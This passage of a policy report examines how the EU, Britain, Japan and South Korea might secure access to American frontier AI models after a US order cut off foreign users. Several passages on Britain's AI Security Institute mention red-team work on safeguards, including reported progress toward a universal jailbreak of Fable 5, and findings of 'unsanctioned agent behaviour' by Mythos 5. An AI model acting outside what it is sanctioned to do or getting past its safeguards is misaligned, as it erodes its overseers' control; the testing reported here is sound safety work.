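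Under an escrow agreement, a neutral party would hold a copy of the weights and release it to the ally if certain events occurred, such as a suspension lasting more than 30 days. Microsoft made a similar promise for its cloud software in April 2025, when it said it would keep backup copies of its code in Switzerland and give European partners the legal right to use them if necessary. The weights alone would not keep a hospital system running, so the deposit would also have to include the software that runs the model, and the ally would need enough compute and a team that had practised the switch.

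Washington might well refuse to let the weights be held in an allied data centre. Sending them abroad is an export, and Biden's abandoned chip rule would also have restricted exports of the most advanced closed models. American officials would also reasonably fear theft, because the host would have physical access to the machines. Europeans already worry that American cloud companies could use such access to get at their data, and the same flaws in protective chips could expose the weights.

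A supplier cannot guarantee notice before suspension on its own, although this looks like the easiest term to obtain. Microsoft promised in April 2025 to contest any order to suspend its European cloud services, and to write this into its contracts with European governments. But litigation takes months, and Anthropic switched its models off within hours of the June order. An ally would therefore need the US government to promise notice and to define narrowly the emergencies in which the promise did not apply.

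The right to continue operating after a cut-off would be the most valuable of the four and the hardest to secure. A disconnected copy would still run, but the United States claims that its export law applies to American technology abroad. A French hospital could perhaps ignore that law if its government told it to, but a French bank with a branch in New York probably couldn't. The agreement would have to exempt copies already installed from any suspension, and their users from American penalties.

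### Would any of this have helped in June 2026?

ICLE's main objection to the proposed levels is that no rule about ownership, certification or the citizenship of staff would have preserved access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order controlled who could use the models, while the bill regulates the cloud services that deliver them. Level 4 would have prevented the loss of access only by barring the American models from sensitive work.

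Google has listed ICLE among the outside organisations to which its American public policy team makes substantial contributions, and Google would benefit if the EU dropped the ownership tests, as ICLE recommends. This is a reason to check ICLE's claims, but its claim about June is correct. A German company with German staff would have lost access to the models along with everyone else.

The objection is weaker against measures that give an ally a copy of the model. ICLE accepts that weights on European infrastructure would offer partial protection, but thinks Washington's consent would depend on Europe's leverage. It wants Europe to build so many data centres for American AI companies that cutting Europe off would hurt those companies too. That would take time, because connecting a data centre to the electricity grid can take 3 to 10 years, according to the Commission impact assessment that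 ICLE cites. The bill's 12-month limit on granting permits does not cover grid connections.

Even escrow would have helped little in June. Fable 5 was so new that the escrow agent would most likely have held an earlier model, and the earlier models never went offline. Escrow would protect an ally against a much broader cut-off that included those models.

Escrow would also protect the ally for only a limited time, because a stored model soon falls behind. Anthropic went from Mythos Preview to Mythos 5.1 in about six months. Suppose a developer released a new model every four months and, to protect its lead, deposited each one six months after release. On the day of a cut-off, the newest model in escrow would be 6 to 10 months old. A year later it would be 18 to 22 months old, and the ally could not replace it.

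An old model might still serve a tax office for years, since staff can give it new forms and rules, but a cyber defence agency would need a newer one within months. A stored model also receives no repairs, so an army that relied on a disconnected AGI could face opponents who had learned to manipulate it.

An ally could ask for shorter delays between release and deposit, or for the right and the technical knowledge to keep training the model. Further training would keep the model from becoming outdated as quickly, if the ally had the compute and researchers. It would also make the ally a potential competitor, which is a reason for the United States to refuse.

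## The United Kingdom: close integration with American firms and government

While the EU has debated how to protect itself from American suppliers, Britain has tried to become a partner that American companies and officials want to keep. It has a technology agreement with the US government and memoranda with Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and its AI Security Institute tests many American models before release. On the scale in the first section, these arrangements give Britain privileged access, one step above ordinary customer access. None of them is legally binding, and Britain has no vote in any American AI project.

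### The Technology Prosperity Deal

Trump and Keir Starmer, then the British prime minister, agreed the Technology Prosperity Deal during Trump's state visit in September 2025. The White House's *Memorandum of Understanding*, the full text of the deal, covers AI, nuclear energy and quantum technology. On AI, the governments intend to run joint research programmes, allocate public computing time to shared projects and promote "pro-innovation" policy. They also intend to promote exports of both countries' chips, data centres and models. Britain sells few of these, so in practice it would mostly be promoting American ones.

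The closing clauses create no legal obligations and commit neither government to spend money. They also say the memorandum takes effect only alongside "substantive progress" on a wider trade deal, which let Washington hold up cooperation on AI over an unrelated dispute, as it did within three months. Free Malaysia Today's *UK looks to restart cooperation after US suspends tech deal* (2025) reports that American officials were frustrated by British rules on food and industrial goods. Washington Examiner's *US pauses ‘historic’ technology agreement with UK over trade concerns* (2025) reports that the British complained that Washington was asking for concessions outside the technology partnership. The complaint was accurate, but Britain had signed a memorandum that tied the partnership to progress on the trade deal.

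*The UK-US Tech Deal Exposes the Limits of Britain's AI Ambitions* (Kirkwood, 2026) reports that talks restarted in February 2026 but have only partly revived the deal. The main obstacles are Britain's online safety law and its Digital Services Tax, which takes 2 per cent of what large search engines, social networks and online marketplaces earn from British users. Days before Andy Burnham succeeded Starmer as prime minister that summer, British diplomats assured Trump's officials that Burnham would not target American technology companies, according to PoliticsHome's *UK Diplomats Sought To Reassure US Over Tech Policy* (2026). In August Burnham's government said it was willing to discuss the tax.

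In a separate announcement, Microsoft, Nvidia, OpenAI, Google and the cloud company CoreWeave said they would invest a larger sum, £31 billion, in Britain, mostly in AI infrastructure. The pledges were not binding, and companies have since abandoned some of them. In April 2026 OpenAI pulled out of its project, Stargate UK, which would have run its models on British soil for customers who needed that.

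BISI's *US-UK Tech Prosperity Deal* describes a lopsided relationship in which Britain wanted the deal as proof that it was still attractive after Brexit, while the United States saw Britain as one partner among many. Even so, Peter Kyle, the business secretary, liked the format enough to propose a similar deal to the EU on 5 June 2026 (Martuscelli, 2026, *UK business secretary moots tech deal with EU*). The Commerce Department cut off Anthropic's foreign users a week later.

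### What the companies promised

Britain's agreements with the developers are also memoranda of understanding, meaning statements of intent that neither side could enforce in court.

| Partner and date | What Britain offers | What Britain hopes to receive | Binding? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, February 2025 | Opportunities to try its models in public services | Better services, and cooperation with the AI Security Institute | No |
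| OpenAI, July 2025 | Opportunities in public services, and possible sites for data centres | Investment, and technical information for the institute | No |
| Google DeepMind, December 2025 | A role in British science and education | Priority use of scientific AI tools, and an automated laboratory | No |

Google's cloud business made a separate agreement in July 2025 to help train up to 100,000 civil servants and replace old government computer systems. Kyle, then technology secretary, wanted to free departments from "ball and chain" contracts with their existing suppliers. A department that rebuilds its systems around Google's cloud could find Google just as hard to leave.

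The memoranda mainly give the companies a good position with a large customer, but the companies must still win any contracts. The memoranda do not guarantee Britain access. Even if they had, a company could not have honoured the guarantee in June 2026, because Lutnick's order would have overridden it.

### Early access for the AI Security Institute

The British government set up the AI Security Institute in 2023. Its staff measure how much a new model could help someone carry out a cyberattack or make a biological weapon, and they try to break its safeguards. The leading developers voluntarily let the institute test their models before release, and Bloomberg calls it the best-funded government-backed AI body in the world, according to *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026).

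The UK's AI Security Institute gives developers a skilled team that does not compete with them and can draw on British intelligence's knowledge of attackers. It also gives the US government a partner for its own testing body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The White House's *President Trump Signs Technology Prosperity Deal with United Kingdom* (2025) lists the two bodies' planned joint work, including developing ways to measure models, improving understanding of the most advanced ones and exchanging staff.

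This arrangement worked for Mythos Preview in April 2026, when the institute was one of the few foreign bodies able to evaluate the model. It broke down on 1 September, when Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 without giving the institute access. According to IT Pro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, this was the first time the institute had missed pre-release testing of an Anthropic model. British officials feared a "wider protectionist shift" among American technology companies. Publicly, the Cabinet Office stressed that the institute was still working with Anthropic and had just tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release.

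At first this looked like Anthropic's own choice, and *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (Ruberry, 2026) reported it that way. Two weeks later, *Politico* reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from the institute until American officials had tested them. The request affected Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026). The White House wanted to secure American systems before partners saw the models, according to *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (Deccan Chronicle, 2026), and a senior official told *Politico* that it made the request "because they're American companies".

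The official also called this the policy for every new frontier model. If so, American testers must have finished with GPT-6 Astra before the British saw it. Britain would then see new models before other allies but after the United States, and its head start would depend on how quickly the Americans worked.

In October, about six weeks after the launch of Mythos 5.1, the White House withdrew the request. The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026) cites a *Telegraph* report that developers may again share models with the institute before release. *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* (Butcher, 2026) attributes the change to behind-the-scenes lobbying by Kanishka Narayan, Britain's AI minister. The reversal gave Britain no right to see the models, and the White House could repeat its request for the next release.

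### Influence or only information?

OpenAI and Anthropic have changed their products in response to the institute's findings. In September 2025 OpenAI said the institute's testers had found weaknesses in the safeguards against biological misuse in GPT-5 and ChatGPT agent, a version of ChatGPT that carries out tasks on its own. OpenAI fixed some by changing the products and others by retraining its filters. Anthropic said the same month that it had restructured its safeguards in response to an attack discovered by British and American government testers.

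In these cases the testers changed how well a company guarded its model, but there is no public case of the institute stopping or delaying a release. The release of Fable 5 shows how little the institute can do if a developer wants to go ahead. Anthropic released the model on 9 June 2026. That day, according to The Stack, Xander Davies, who leads the institute's red team (staff who attack a system to find its flaws), wrote that colleagues had made "substantial progress towards a universal jailbreak", a single method that defeats a model's safeguards across many kinds of request. Anthropic kept the model on sale until the US government intervened three days later.

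The intervention followed a report from Amazon's researchers, and nothing published connects it to Davies's warning, though the institute may have told American officials more in private. Unlike the institute, the Commerce Department could force the model offline, so British testers probably have the most influence when they persuade American officials.

Relying on developers' goodwill could also make the institute reluctant to embarrass them. There is little sign of this so far, since the institute has published findings about "unsanctioned agent behaviour" by Mythos 5.

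Even without influence, a government that knows what the next models can do has time to prepare its defences. The day after the *Telegraph* report, Narayan was due to announce stricter rules for reporting AI-related security breaches in critical infrastructure, and the government plans to use frontier AI to protect its own departments. The institute also gives Britain people who understand frontier models well, though knowing how to test models is not enough to build one. Washington cannot take back their knowledge, just as it could not take back what British scientists had learned at Los Alamos.

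### Britain and the June cut-off

The June order made no exception for the British hospitals and financial firms that had just begun to use Fable 5. It also shut out cyber defenders working for America's international partners, as Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) notes.

Starmer's government is known mainly for privately lobbying the White House in June, without success, to exempt British citizens from an order still in force. Private lobbying worked in October, but Narayan was asking for much less. Britain wanted one government body, with staff it could vet, to test models that American officials could examine first. Britain's closeness to Washington seems to help its security officials more than its hospitals or companies.

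### AUKUS as a test

Australia, Britain and the United States formed the AUKUS defence pact in 2021. Its first part covers nuclear-powered submarines, and its second, Pillar II, covers other military technology, including AI, quantum technology and autonomous vehicles. If Washington would share advanced AI resources with any allies, Australia and Britain should be among the first.

Sofi (2026), in *Washington Built the AI Infrastructure AUKUS Needs*, argues that AUKUS allies were locked out of the Genesis Mission, which is connecting federal supercomputers large enough for military AI. American companies can use them through cooperative research agreements, standard contracts under which a federal laboratory and a firm share equipment and results. The only provision for foreign partners is one sentence about exploring collaboration "to the extent appropriate". All 24 organisations that signed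 up in December 2025 were American. Sofi thinks this leaves AUKUS allies with three poor choices: build their own supercomputers, negotiate security arrangements with commercial cloud companies for each programme, or request American computing time case by case. He expects the lack of access to cripple Pillar II.

Official documents confirm that allies had no equivalent of the companies' agreements, but they also show that Washington did not generally reject allied access. The Technology Prosperity Deal, which Britain and the United States signed two months before the Genesis order, provides for an updated partnership between Britain's science ministry and the US Department of Energy, including on computing. But that promise is non-binding, focuses on civilian science and does not include Australia. Washington suspended the deal the same month the Department of Energy announced its 24 American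 partners.

Japan's agreement of June 2026, three months after Sofi wrote, is better evidence against a general lockout. Japan is not in AUKUS, but its researchers are to use American supercomputers. The Genesis order let officials choose partners, and Japan offered $500 million. Money and a matching research programme may have mattered more than belonging to a military pact.

Britain has since moved closer to the Pentagon. On 22 September, the Prime Minister's Office's *Prime Minister drives global work on artificial intelligence at UNGA* (2026) announced a British-American partnership on AI and autonomy. It links the defence ministry's Rapid AI Delivery Taskforce with the Pentagon's digital and AI office and is meant to build on AUKUS. Business Quarter's *UK-US AI partnership targets critical infrastructure* (2026) notes that the government has published no timetable, budget or list of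 projects. The announcement does not mention the Department of Energy's computers or give Australia a role. On the day Burnham announced the partnership, Anthropic and OpenAI released the three models that the White House wanted kept from British testers.

Pillar II has made progress without Genesis. In September, a British underwater drone fired a torpedo developed by the United States and Australia, the first such launch by either Britain or the United States. The test is weak evidence about AI, though, because launching a torpedo from a drone does not require a large model trained on a supercomputer.

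The more important weakness for an AGI project is that one part of the US government may trust Britain when another does not. Washington relaxed its export controls on defence trade with Britain and Australia in 2024, but the Commerce Department's order two years later made no exception for their citizens. AUKUS was not designed to cover the Department of Energy, so Britain would need a new agreement to join an AGI project run by that department. Sofi suggests that such an agreement should keep models trained on an ally's classified data under that ally's control, with technical safeguards against the United States using them on its own.

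### The argument at home

Ministers have defended integration mainly as a way to attract investment and strengthen security. Starmer called the 2025 deal "a generational stepchange in our relationship with the US", according to TechRepublic's *US Puts £31B Tech Deal With UK on Hold*. Burnham has said the new defence partnership will bring together "the brightest minds" of both countries.

Critics think Britain has settled for too little. Nick Clegg, a former deputy prime minister who later worked for Meta, dismissed the 2025 deal as "sloppy seconds from Silicon Valley". In February 2025, a House of Lords committee had warned that Britain was becoming an "incubator economy", which develops technology companies for others to own. Kirkwood criticises the Starmer government for counting on American money for growth, and questions what Britain gains from the technology deal. Campaigners have urged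 Burnham not to trade away the digital tax.

Before taking office, Burnham suggested that he would regulate more firmly and give up "tech boosterism", but Kirkwood calls his approach so far "scattered". According to *'Rise to this moment'* (Stan, 2026), Burnham's first speech to the United Nations combined support for the American defence partnership with a push for global AI rules that Trump rejects. Narayan, who had just regained access for the institute, prepared a speech saying that frontier developers could not be left to regulate themselves. Integration has not stopped Britain from disagreeing with Washington about AI safety, but the government has been more cautious about the digital tax, over which Trump has threatened tariffs.

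Britain is also paying for some capacity of its own. In June 2025 the government set aside up to £500 million for a Sovereign AI Unit to support British AI companies, and £750 million for a supercomputer in Edinburgh. The unit's budget is about a fifth of what Mistral raised in one funding round. Britain's existing public AI supercomputer, Isambard-AI in Bristol, has about 5,400 Nvidia chips, while the smallest planned European gigafactory would have 75,000.

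But Isambard-AI has more chips than the 4,000 that Mistral used to train Large 4 in about two months. Isambard-AI's chips date from 2023 and many research groups share them, so training a similar model would take longer and interrupt other work. Still, Britain may have enough public compute for an emergency fallback, though it lacks a British-owned developer with Mistral's experience.

Google DeepMind has that experience, and *Middle Powers Must Win the AI Deployment Race*, a commentary by three guest contributors, counts the company among Britain's strengths. But Google has owned DeepMind since 2014. Butcher lists it among the developers whose unreleased models the institute could test again in October. If that is right, British officials needed Washington's approval to test models from a laboratory in London. An order worded like the one in June, which barred Anthropic's foreign employees,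 could even bar DeepMind's British staff from a model they had helped to build. Britain could restrict exports of work done in London, but it is not known to have threatened to do so.

RUSI's *Middle Powers Must Win the AI Deployment Race*, by Broderick McDonald, Connor Attridge and Alexandra MacEachern, would leave building AGI to the United States and China. It argues that a model close to the best is good enough for most work in factories, hospitals and shipping, and that Britain would gain more from using such models widely and safely than from training a slightly better one. It proposes that Britain and Canada fund defence applications together, buy jointly and share testing.

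The argument suits Britain, which has good universities and many start-ups but cannot realistically match American spending. The June cut-off did little damage, because Anthropic's older models stayed available throughout. The argument is weaker if AGI arrives. A country that used AI in every hospital and port would gain more from access and suffer more from losing it. In the formula from the first section, suppose that wide use raises the value of lasting access, *A*, from 100 to 130 and lowers the value of being cut off, *C*, from 10 to 0. With *I* still at 40, the chance of lasting access that Britain would need before accepting dependence falls only slightly, from 33 to 31 per cent.

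Britain could improve those odds by designing its services so that they can switch to another supplier or to an open-weight model. Most of the skills needed to use AI well would still be useful after a switch. If hospitals and ministries build everything around one American company's products, a deployment strategy would leave Britain more dependent than it is now, without giving it any more say over the models.

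## Japan: reliance on the alliance and investment at home

Japan depends on the United States for its defence even more than Britain does. It has no nuclear weapons, hosts about 54,000 American troops, and relies on a 1960 treaty that commits the United States to defend it. Nearby China has put pressure on Japan since November 2025, when Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi suggested that a Chinese attack on Taiwan could lead Japan to use force. China urged its citizens not to travel to Japan, and in January 2026 it restricted exports to Japan of goods with possible military uses. A quarrel with the United States over AI would be much riskier for Japan than for France.

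Japan also has more to offer than most allies. Its companies make about half of the world's silicon wafers and most of its photoresist, the light-sensitive coating used to print circuits on them. In 2023 the government restricted exports of 23 kinds of chip-making equipment, closely following American controls aimed at China. The EU avoided promising to do the same when it joined Pax Silica, which Japan had helped found six months earlier. So Japan has already given Washington much of what it might have traded for an access guarantee.

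### Japanese money under American direction

Japan agreed in a memorandum of 4 September 2025 to invest $550 billion in the United States by 19 January 2029. The memorandum was part of a trade deal that set a 15 per cent tariff on most Japanese exports, and it lists AI and semiconductors among the sectors for investment. The American president picks the projects on the advice of a committee that the commerce secretary chairs. The committee consults Japanese representatives, but they have no vote. Japan then has at least 45 business days to pay. It can refuse, but the United States may raise tariffs in response. The two countries split the proceeds equally up to an agreed sum, after which the United States keeps 90 per cent.

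MacAskill's proposal would treat allies much better, giving them votes and profits in proportion to what they pay. The memorandum shows that Japan will join a large American-led programme in which it has no vote, but Japan signed under the threat of higher tariffs. The memorandum is also not legally binding, and Japanese officials expected most of the money to be loans and guarantees from state-backed lenders. In February 2026 Trump announced the first three projects. The largest was a $33 billion gas power station in Ohio, which a subsidiary of the Japanese technology investor SoftBank is to run.

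By early 2026, SoftBank had committed about $65 billion to OpenAI for a stake of roughly 13 per cent. That is nearly as large as the 15 per cent that MacAskill would divide among eight allied governments, but it belongs to a company. A nonprofit foundation appoints OpenAI's board. When SoftBank and OpenAI announced their Stargate data centre venture in January 2025, they made SoftBank responsible for finance and OpenAI for operations. SoftBank's stake gives the Japanese government a useful contact, but no right to OpenAI's models.

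The two governments also signed a Technology Prosperity Deal in Tokyo on 28 October 2025. Like the British deal, it is a memorandum of intentions. It covers AI, quantum technology, fusion, space and other fields. The governments promise to promote AI exports together and to have their AI testing bodies cooperate, but the deal does not guarantee Japan access to frontier models. The Genesis Mission agreement of June 2026 goes further by giving Japanese researchers the same permissions as Americans on the shared projects.

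| Japanese commitment | Approximate size | Who decides how to use the money |
|---|---|---|
| Investment under the trade deal | $550 billion | The American president, after consultation |
| SoftBank's stake in OpenAI | $65 billion | OpenAI |
| Public support for the chipmaker Rapidus | ¥2.9 trillion ($18 billion) | Rapidus, with a government veto over major decisions |
| Public support for the AI developer Noetra | Up to ¥1 trillion ($6 billion) | Noetra, under a Japanese government commission |
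| Genesis Mission | $500 million | Joint working groups |

### Rapidus, the AI law and Noetra

Eight Japanese companies founded Rapidus in 2022 to bring production of the most advanced chips back to Japan. It is building a factory in Hokkaido and aims to begin mass production in 2027. The government plans to bring its total support to about ¥2.9 trillion by March 2028, which is close to the $19 billion that MacAskill's project would need from an average ally. So Japan could probably afford a junior place in an AGI project, though it might have to choose between that and its next chip factory. The government received a special share with veto rights in return for supporting Rapidus, which it did not get for the $550 billion. But Rapidus still depends on American technology, because its manufacturing process comes from IBM.

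Japan's parliament passed an AI law in May 2025 that sets no fines for developers. The law lets officials investigate harmful uses of AI and give advice, and it requires the government to adopt a national plan. The cabinet adopted the first plan in December 2025 and replaced it within seven months. American companies have far less to object to in the law than in the EU's AI Act, but Japan also has fewer legal duties it could offer to relax in negotiations.

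Noetra is the largest project to develop AI models under this policy. The Next Web's *Japan is building a 140MW AI factory for robots* describes it as a private consortium in which SoftBank, NEC, Sony and Honda hold the majority. It has 44 investors, including carmakers, steelmakers, banks and robot manufacturers. The economy ministry chose Noetra's group for support on 30 June 2026, according to News On Japan's *METI to Provide 1 Trillion Yen to SoftBank Alliance and Others*. That was 18 days after the order against Anthropic, but the ministry had been planning the programme since 2025.

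In the year to March 2027, Noetra plans to start with a reasoning model that is good at Japanese. It aims to have a model that handles text, images, video and sound by fiscal 2028, and one that can interpret physical space well enough to guide machines by fiscal 2030. Japan's factories hold data that American developers lack, and its shrinking workforce gives it a strong reason to automate. According to 蕃新聞's *日本44家巨頭結盟共組「Noetra」，斥資兆圓打造國家級AI平台，確立技術主權！* (2026), Noetra's president, Hironobu Tamba, wants to offer the world a "third option" beside American and Chinese AI, and Japan hopes to take more than 30 per cent of the robot market by 2040.

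None of this amounts to a Japanese AGI project. Noetra could give Japanese industry better robots and the government a usable fallback model, but it is not trying to match the American developers at everything. IDC's *Japan's National AI Infrastructure* (2026) warns that the investors may not share their most valuable data, because many compete with one another. If each demands a model suited to its own products, the result could be "optimal for no one".

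### Who controls Noetra's 27,500 chips?

Noetra will begin on computers that Japanese providers already operate. Its own data centre, in Sakai near Osaka, is due to start running in June 2028. The centre is planned to have 27,500 Rubin AI chips, 13,750 general-purpose processors and 140 megawatts of capacity (NVIDIA, 2026), with 382 racks of 72 AI chips each (James, 2026, *Nvidia and Japan unveil world's first national AI infrastructure*). Nvidia also supplies the networking and the overall system design, so Noetra could not easily replace one part with another company's product.

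American control would be strongest before the chips arrive. Nvidia is subject to US export law wherever its chips are made. Japan has had favourable treatment under that law, and Biden's abandoned chip rule would not have capped exports to it. But the Commerce Department stopped Anthropic serving foreigners with only a letter, and it could send Nvidia a similar letter about Japan. Construction of Noetra's building is due to last from April 2027 to June 2028. If Washington halted deliveries halfway through, the building would be half empty and no other supplier could fill it quickly.

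Once the racks are running, the United States would have less power over them. It could stop Nvidia from sending spare parts, software updates and engineers, and American re-export rules would still restrict where Noetra could send the chips. But the installed machines would not stop at once. If 5 per cent failed each year and Noetra could not replace them, it would still have about 23,600 after three years. The data centre would decline gradually, as an F-35 fleet would without American support, whereas access to an online American model could be cut off immediately.

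The model weights would be the part safest from a cut-off. Noetra could copy them to other computers in Japan, and if it published them, nobody could take them back. Nvidia describes the planned models as open, while 蕃新聞 reports that Noetra will open them widely to Japanese companies, subject to Japan's foreign trade law. It's unclear whether anyone in the world will be able to download them. A model available only to Japanese companies would still protect Japan from a cut-off, though it would attract fewer users abroad.

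The data centre has about one thirty-sixth of the power of the 5-gigawatt site that Belfield projected for the largest training run of 2030, but it could still cause trouble inside an American-led project. IDC puts the data centre's theoretical performance at 30 or more times that of ABCI 3.0, Japan's leading AI computer, which has about 6,100 Nvidia H200 chips. Thirty times the combined peak speed of those chips is roughly 3.6 × 10<sup>20</sup> low-precision operations a second. A training run using a third of that would pass 10<sup>27</sup> operations in a little over three months. Under MacAskill's draft treaty, Japan would need the project's permission for such a run, and the United States could refuse permission on its own.

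Japan could reduce its reliance on Nvidia in the 2030s. Preferred Networks, whose engineers are helping to lead Noetra's research, designs its own AI chips. In January 2025 it agreed with Rapidus to explore making chips in Japan. If they go ahead, the chips would be both designed and made in Japan, though IBM's technology would still give Washington some leverage over production.

### Japan and the June cut-off

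Japan had worked hard for access to Mythos, approaching both the US government and Anthropic. On 11 and 12 May, Finance Minister Satsuki Katayama met the American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, in Tokyo. By her account in the Financial Services Agency's *Press Conference by KATAYAMA Satsuki, Minister of Finance* (2026), she told him that allies should respond together to AI cyber threats, and he agreed. Three days later, Anthropic's head of global affairs promised cooperation to Masaaki Taira, the ruling party's cybersecurity chief, according to Jiji Press' *Anthropic Executive Vows to Cooperate with Japan on Mythos*.

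On 2 June the Japanese government and several banks gained access to Mythos (Jiji Press, *Japanese Govt, Banks among 150 Entities Newly Given Mythos Access*, 2026). According to a Financial Services Agency transcript of 3 June, Katayama attributed this to the agreement with Bessent, who had said access would take two weeks. It took a little over three weeks, while the EU's cybersecurity agency waited about five months. Personal diplomacy probably helped, but Anthropic gave access to organisations in more than 15 countries that day.

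The order of 12 June covered Mythos 5 and Fable 5 but not Mythos Preview, the version Anthropic was offering when it admitted the Japanese institutions, so they may well have kept their access to that version. Katayama told reporters on 16 June that the banks were still setting up their tests, so a suspension was "not necessarily a major issue". It is unclear when Japanese institutions first got Mythos 5.

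Katayama's main complaint, unlike Macron's, was about the risk of cyberattacks. According to the Financial Services Agency transcript, Tokyo feared that releasing the two models worldwide, even for three days, had increased that risk. It had asked Washington whether this was so and had not received a precise official explanation. She added that if Washington controlled what information it released, it would be enough for Japan "to be treated on a most-favored basis". She did not ask for an exemption from the ban.

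Katayama planned to press a second American supplier instead. "Company B", apparently OpenAI, was already testing a model with the Japanese authorities in a limited release, and she wanted to speed up the tests. OpenAI's chief technology officer was in Japan that day, as was Masayoshi Son, the founder of SoftBank, which was working with OpenAI on defensive AI. Having two American suppliers protects Japan if one company fails or loses its licence, but not if an order covers all American frontier models.

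In *Fable 5 の提供再開が示す AI 規制の限界*, a report for the Daiwa Institute of Research, 田邉 and 新田 (2026) suggest that competition from China may have helped end the suspension, because American companies would have lost sales during a long halt while Chinese models caught up. If so, Japan's access is safest when Chinese developers are close behind, and would be less safe if one American project moved far ahead.

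### Insurance or a better seat?

Japan's investment at home can be understood as insurance within the alliance. The Cabinet Office's *Japan's Second Artificial Intelligence Basic Plan* (2026), which the cabinet adopted on 14 July, promises "resilience against disruptions" in defence, critical infrastructure and public administration. The government is already applying this to GENAI, its own AI service, which is available to 180,000 government employees. The plan requires GENAI to avoid excessive dependence on any one model or supplier. Such a service could switch to a Japanese or open-weight model in an emergency, and it costs far less than a national frontier programme.

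The same plan is also evidence that Japan wants more standing as a partner. The government aims to gain "strategic indispensability", autonomy and more negotiating power by strengthening its position in chips, materials, equipment and data centres. Meyers recommends much the same for Europe, so that other countries would hesitate to cut it off.

Even before the June cut-off, the ruling Liberal Democratic Party wanted both to rely on the alliance and to invest at home. In *AI White Paper 2.0*, published in May 2026, a party committee rejected complete self-sufficiency and proposed "open, networked AI sovereignty", under which Japan would secure substitutes in a few vital areas and use the world's best technology elsewhere. The committee named chip-making equipment and wafers as sources of international influence. The July plan uses much of the same language, so the cut-off strengthened an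 existing policy more than it changed it.

The spending fits the second reading better. A government that only wanted insurance could run an open-weight model on a modest reserve of computers. Noetra costs much more, takes years and depends on one American supplier, which would be odd if a cut-off by Washington were the main fear. Much of its purpose is industrial, since Japan needs robots and wants to sell them. But industrial strength also helps in negotiations with Washington. The government doesn't have to choose between the two aims yet, but it would if an American project offered Japan a seat on condition that Noetra stopped training large models.

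Japan is also looking for partners elsewhere. The South China Morning Post's *Japan courts India, Malaysia to escape US-China AI duopoly* (2026) describes regular AI talks with India, which began in April, and a first high-level meeting with France in June. In July, Takaichi and the Indian prime minister, Narendra Modi, agreed to cooperate on data centres and semiconductors. These efforts give Japanese companies new customers and Tokyo some alternatives, but so far they are still talks and involve far less money than Japan has promised the United States.

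### What Japan has asked for

Japan has said openly that it wants early access for its government and banks, information about new risks, a coordinated response among allies, and treatment no worse than any other country's. It sought similar treatment in the 2025 trade talks, where it obtained an assurance that American tariffs on its chips and medicines would be no higher than those on other countries' products. In July the cabinet also made it an official aim to avoid excessive dependence on any country or company, but this is a domestic policy, and Japan is not known to have raised it as a demand with Washington.

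Most-favoured treatment would have done little to guarantee Japan access in June, because the order shut out every foreign country equally. Japan would have needed the same treatment as American organisations, at least once Lutnick began exempting them on 26 June. The Genesis Mission offers a precedent for such equal treatment, but Japan has not publicly asked for the same rule on frontier models.

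Japan's other terms can only be inferred from its actions. Its order for Rubin chips suggests that it would want a guaranteed supply of American hardware, and its spending on Noetra suggests that it would resist a ban on training its own models. Its part in the next fighter programme might suggest that it would want the right to modify an AGI system and a fair share of the engineering. It is hardest to infer whether Japan would insist on a vote on how the United States uses AGI. It insisted on an equal share in the fighter but accepted having no vote on the use of $550 billion. The difference may be that the United States could threaten it with tariffs, while its fighter partners, Britain and Italy, could not.

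## South Korea: national models and American chips

Since 2025, the South Korean government has been paying for general national AI models that could rival the best in the world. This is a more ambitious goal than that of Japan's Noetra, which is mainly meant to serve factories and robots. The South Korean developers train their models on American chips, and the country relies on American troops for its defence.

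### The contest to build a Korean model

The science ministry launched the Sovereign AI Foundation Model project in June 2025. A foundation model is a general model that other companies can adapt for their own products. *Korea's national AI model project adrift as government questions own blueprint* (Nam, 2026) gives the original target as at least 95 per cent of the performance of the world's leading models. The ministry chose five groups of companies, led by Naver Cloud, NC AI, LG AI Research, SK Telecom and the start-up Upstage. It lends them chips, tests their models in stages and drops the weaker groups until two remain.

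A model counts as Korean only if its team trains the weights from scratch. Teams may use a published design, but they may not adapt a foreign model. In January 2026, Naver Cloud was eliminated for using a pretrained image component from the Chinese company Alibaba, while NC AI was eliminated because of its score. The rule does not cover hardware, so a model trained entirely on Nvidia chips can still count as Korean.

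Motif Technologies, a start-up, joined the competition in February to fill a vacant place and was cut in August. *LG AI Research, SK Telecom, Upstage survive next cut* (Lee, 2026) reports that the ministry allotted 40 points to benchmark tests, 35 to experts' opinions and 25 to users'. Motif's model did best on a leading outside benchmark but lost ground on usability. The company objected and asked for the detailed scores. The ministry defended its weighting, which suggests that it cares at least as much about whether Koreans will use a model as about how capable the model is.

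Each remaining team is getting about 1,000 Nvidia B200 chips in the second half of 2026, up from about 768 in the first half. 윤 (2026), in *“전 국민 무료” 한국 정부가 내놓는 AI 서비스, 자세히 들여다봤더니*, puts the cost of the whole project at 530 billion won (about $400 million). The ministry expects to name the two finalists in February 2027.

### What eight notable models amount to

Epoch AI, an American research organisation, counted 59 American, 35 Chinese and 8 Korean entries in its list of notable AI models for 2025. It added four more Korean models in the first half of 2026. Korean ministers often cite the country's third place on this list, and the vice-minister for science, Ryu Je-myung, has called Korea one of the world's "three leading AI powers".

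The count is a poor measure of how close Korea is to the other two. A model can get onto Epoch's list by setting a record on a recognised test, but also through wide use, many citations or historical importance. Each model counts once, whether it is the best in the world or a respectable follower. The list also does not measure how many people in Korea use a model. The science minister, Bae Kyung-hoon, admitted in September that many Korean workplaces still run Chinese open-weight models, according to 서 (2026), in *배경훈 부총리 "독파모 계속된다…프론티어 AI에도 도전*.

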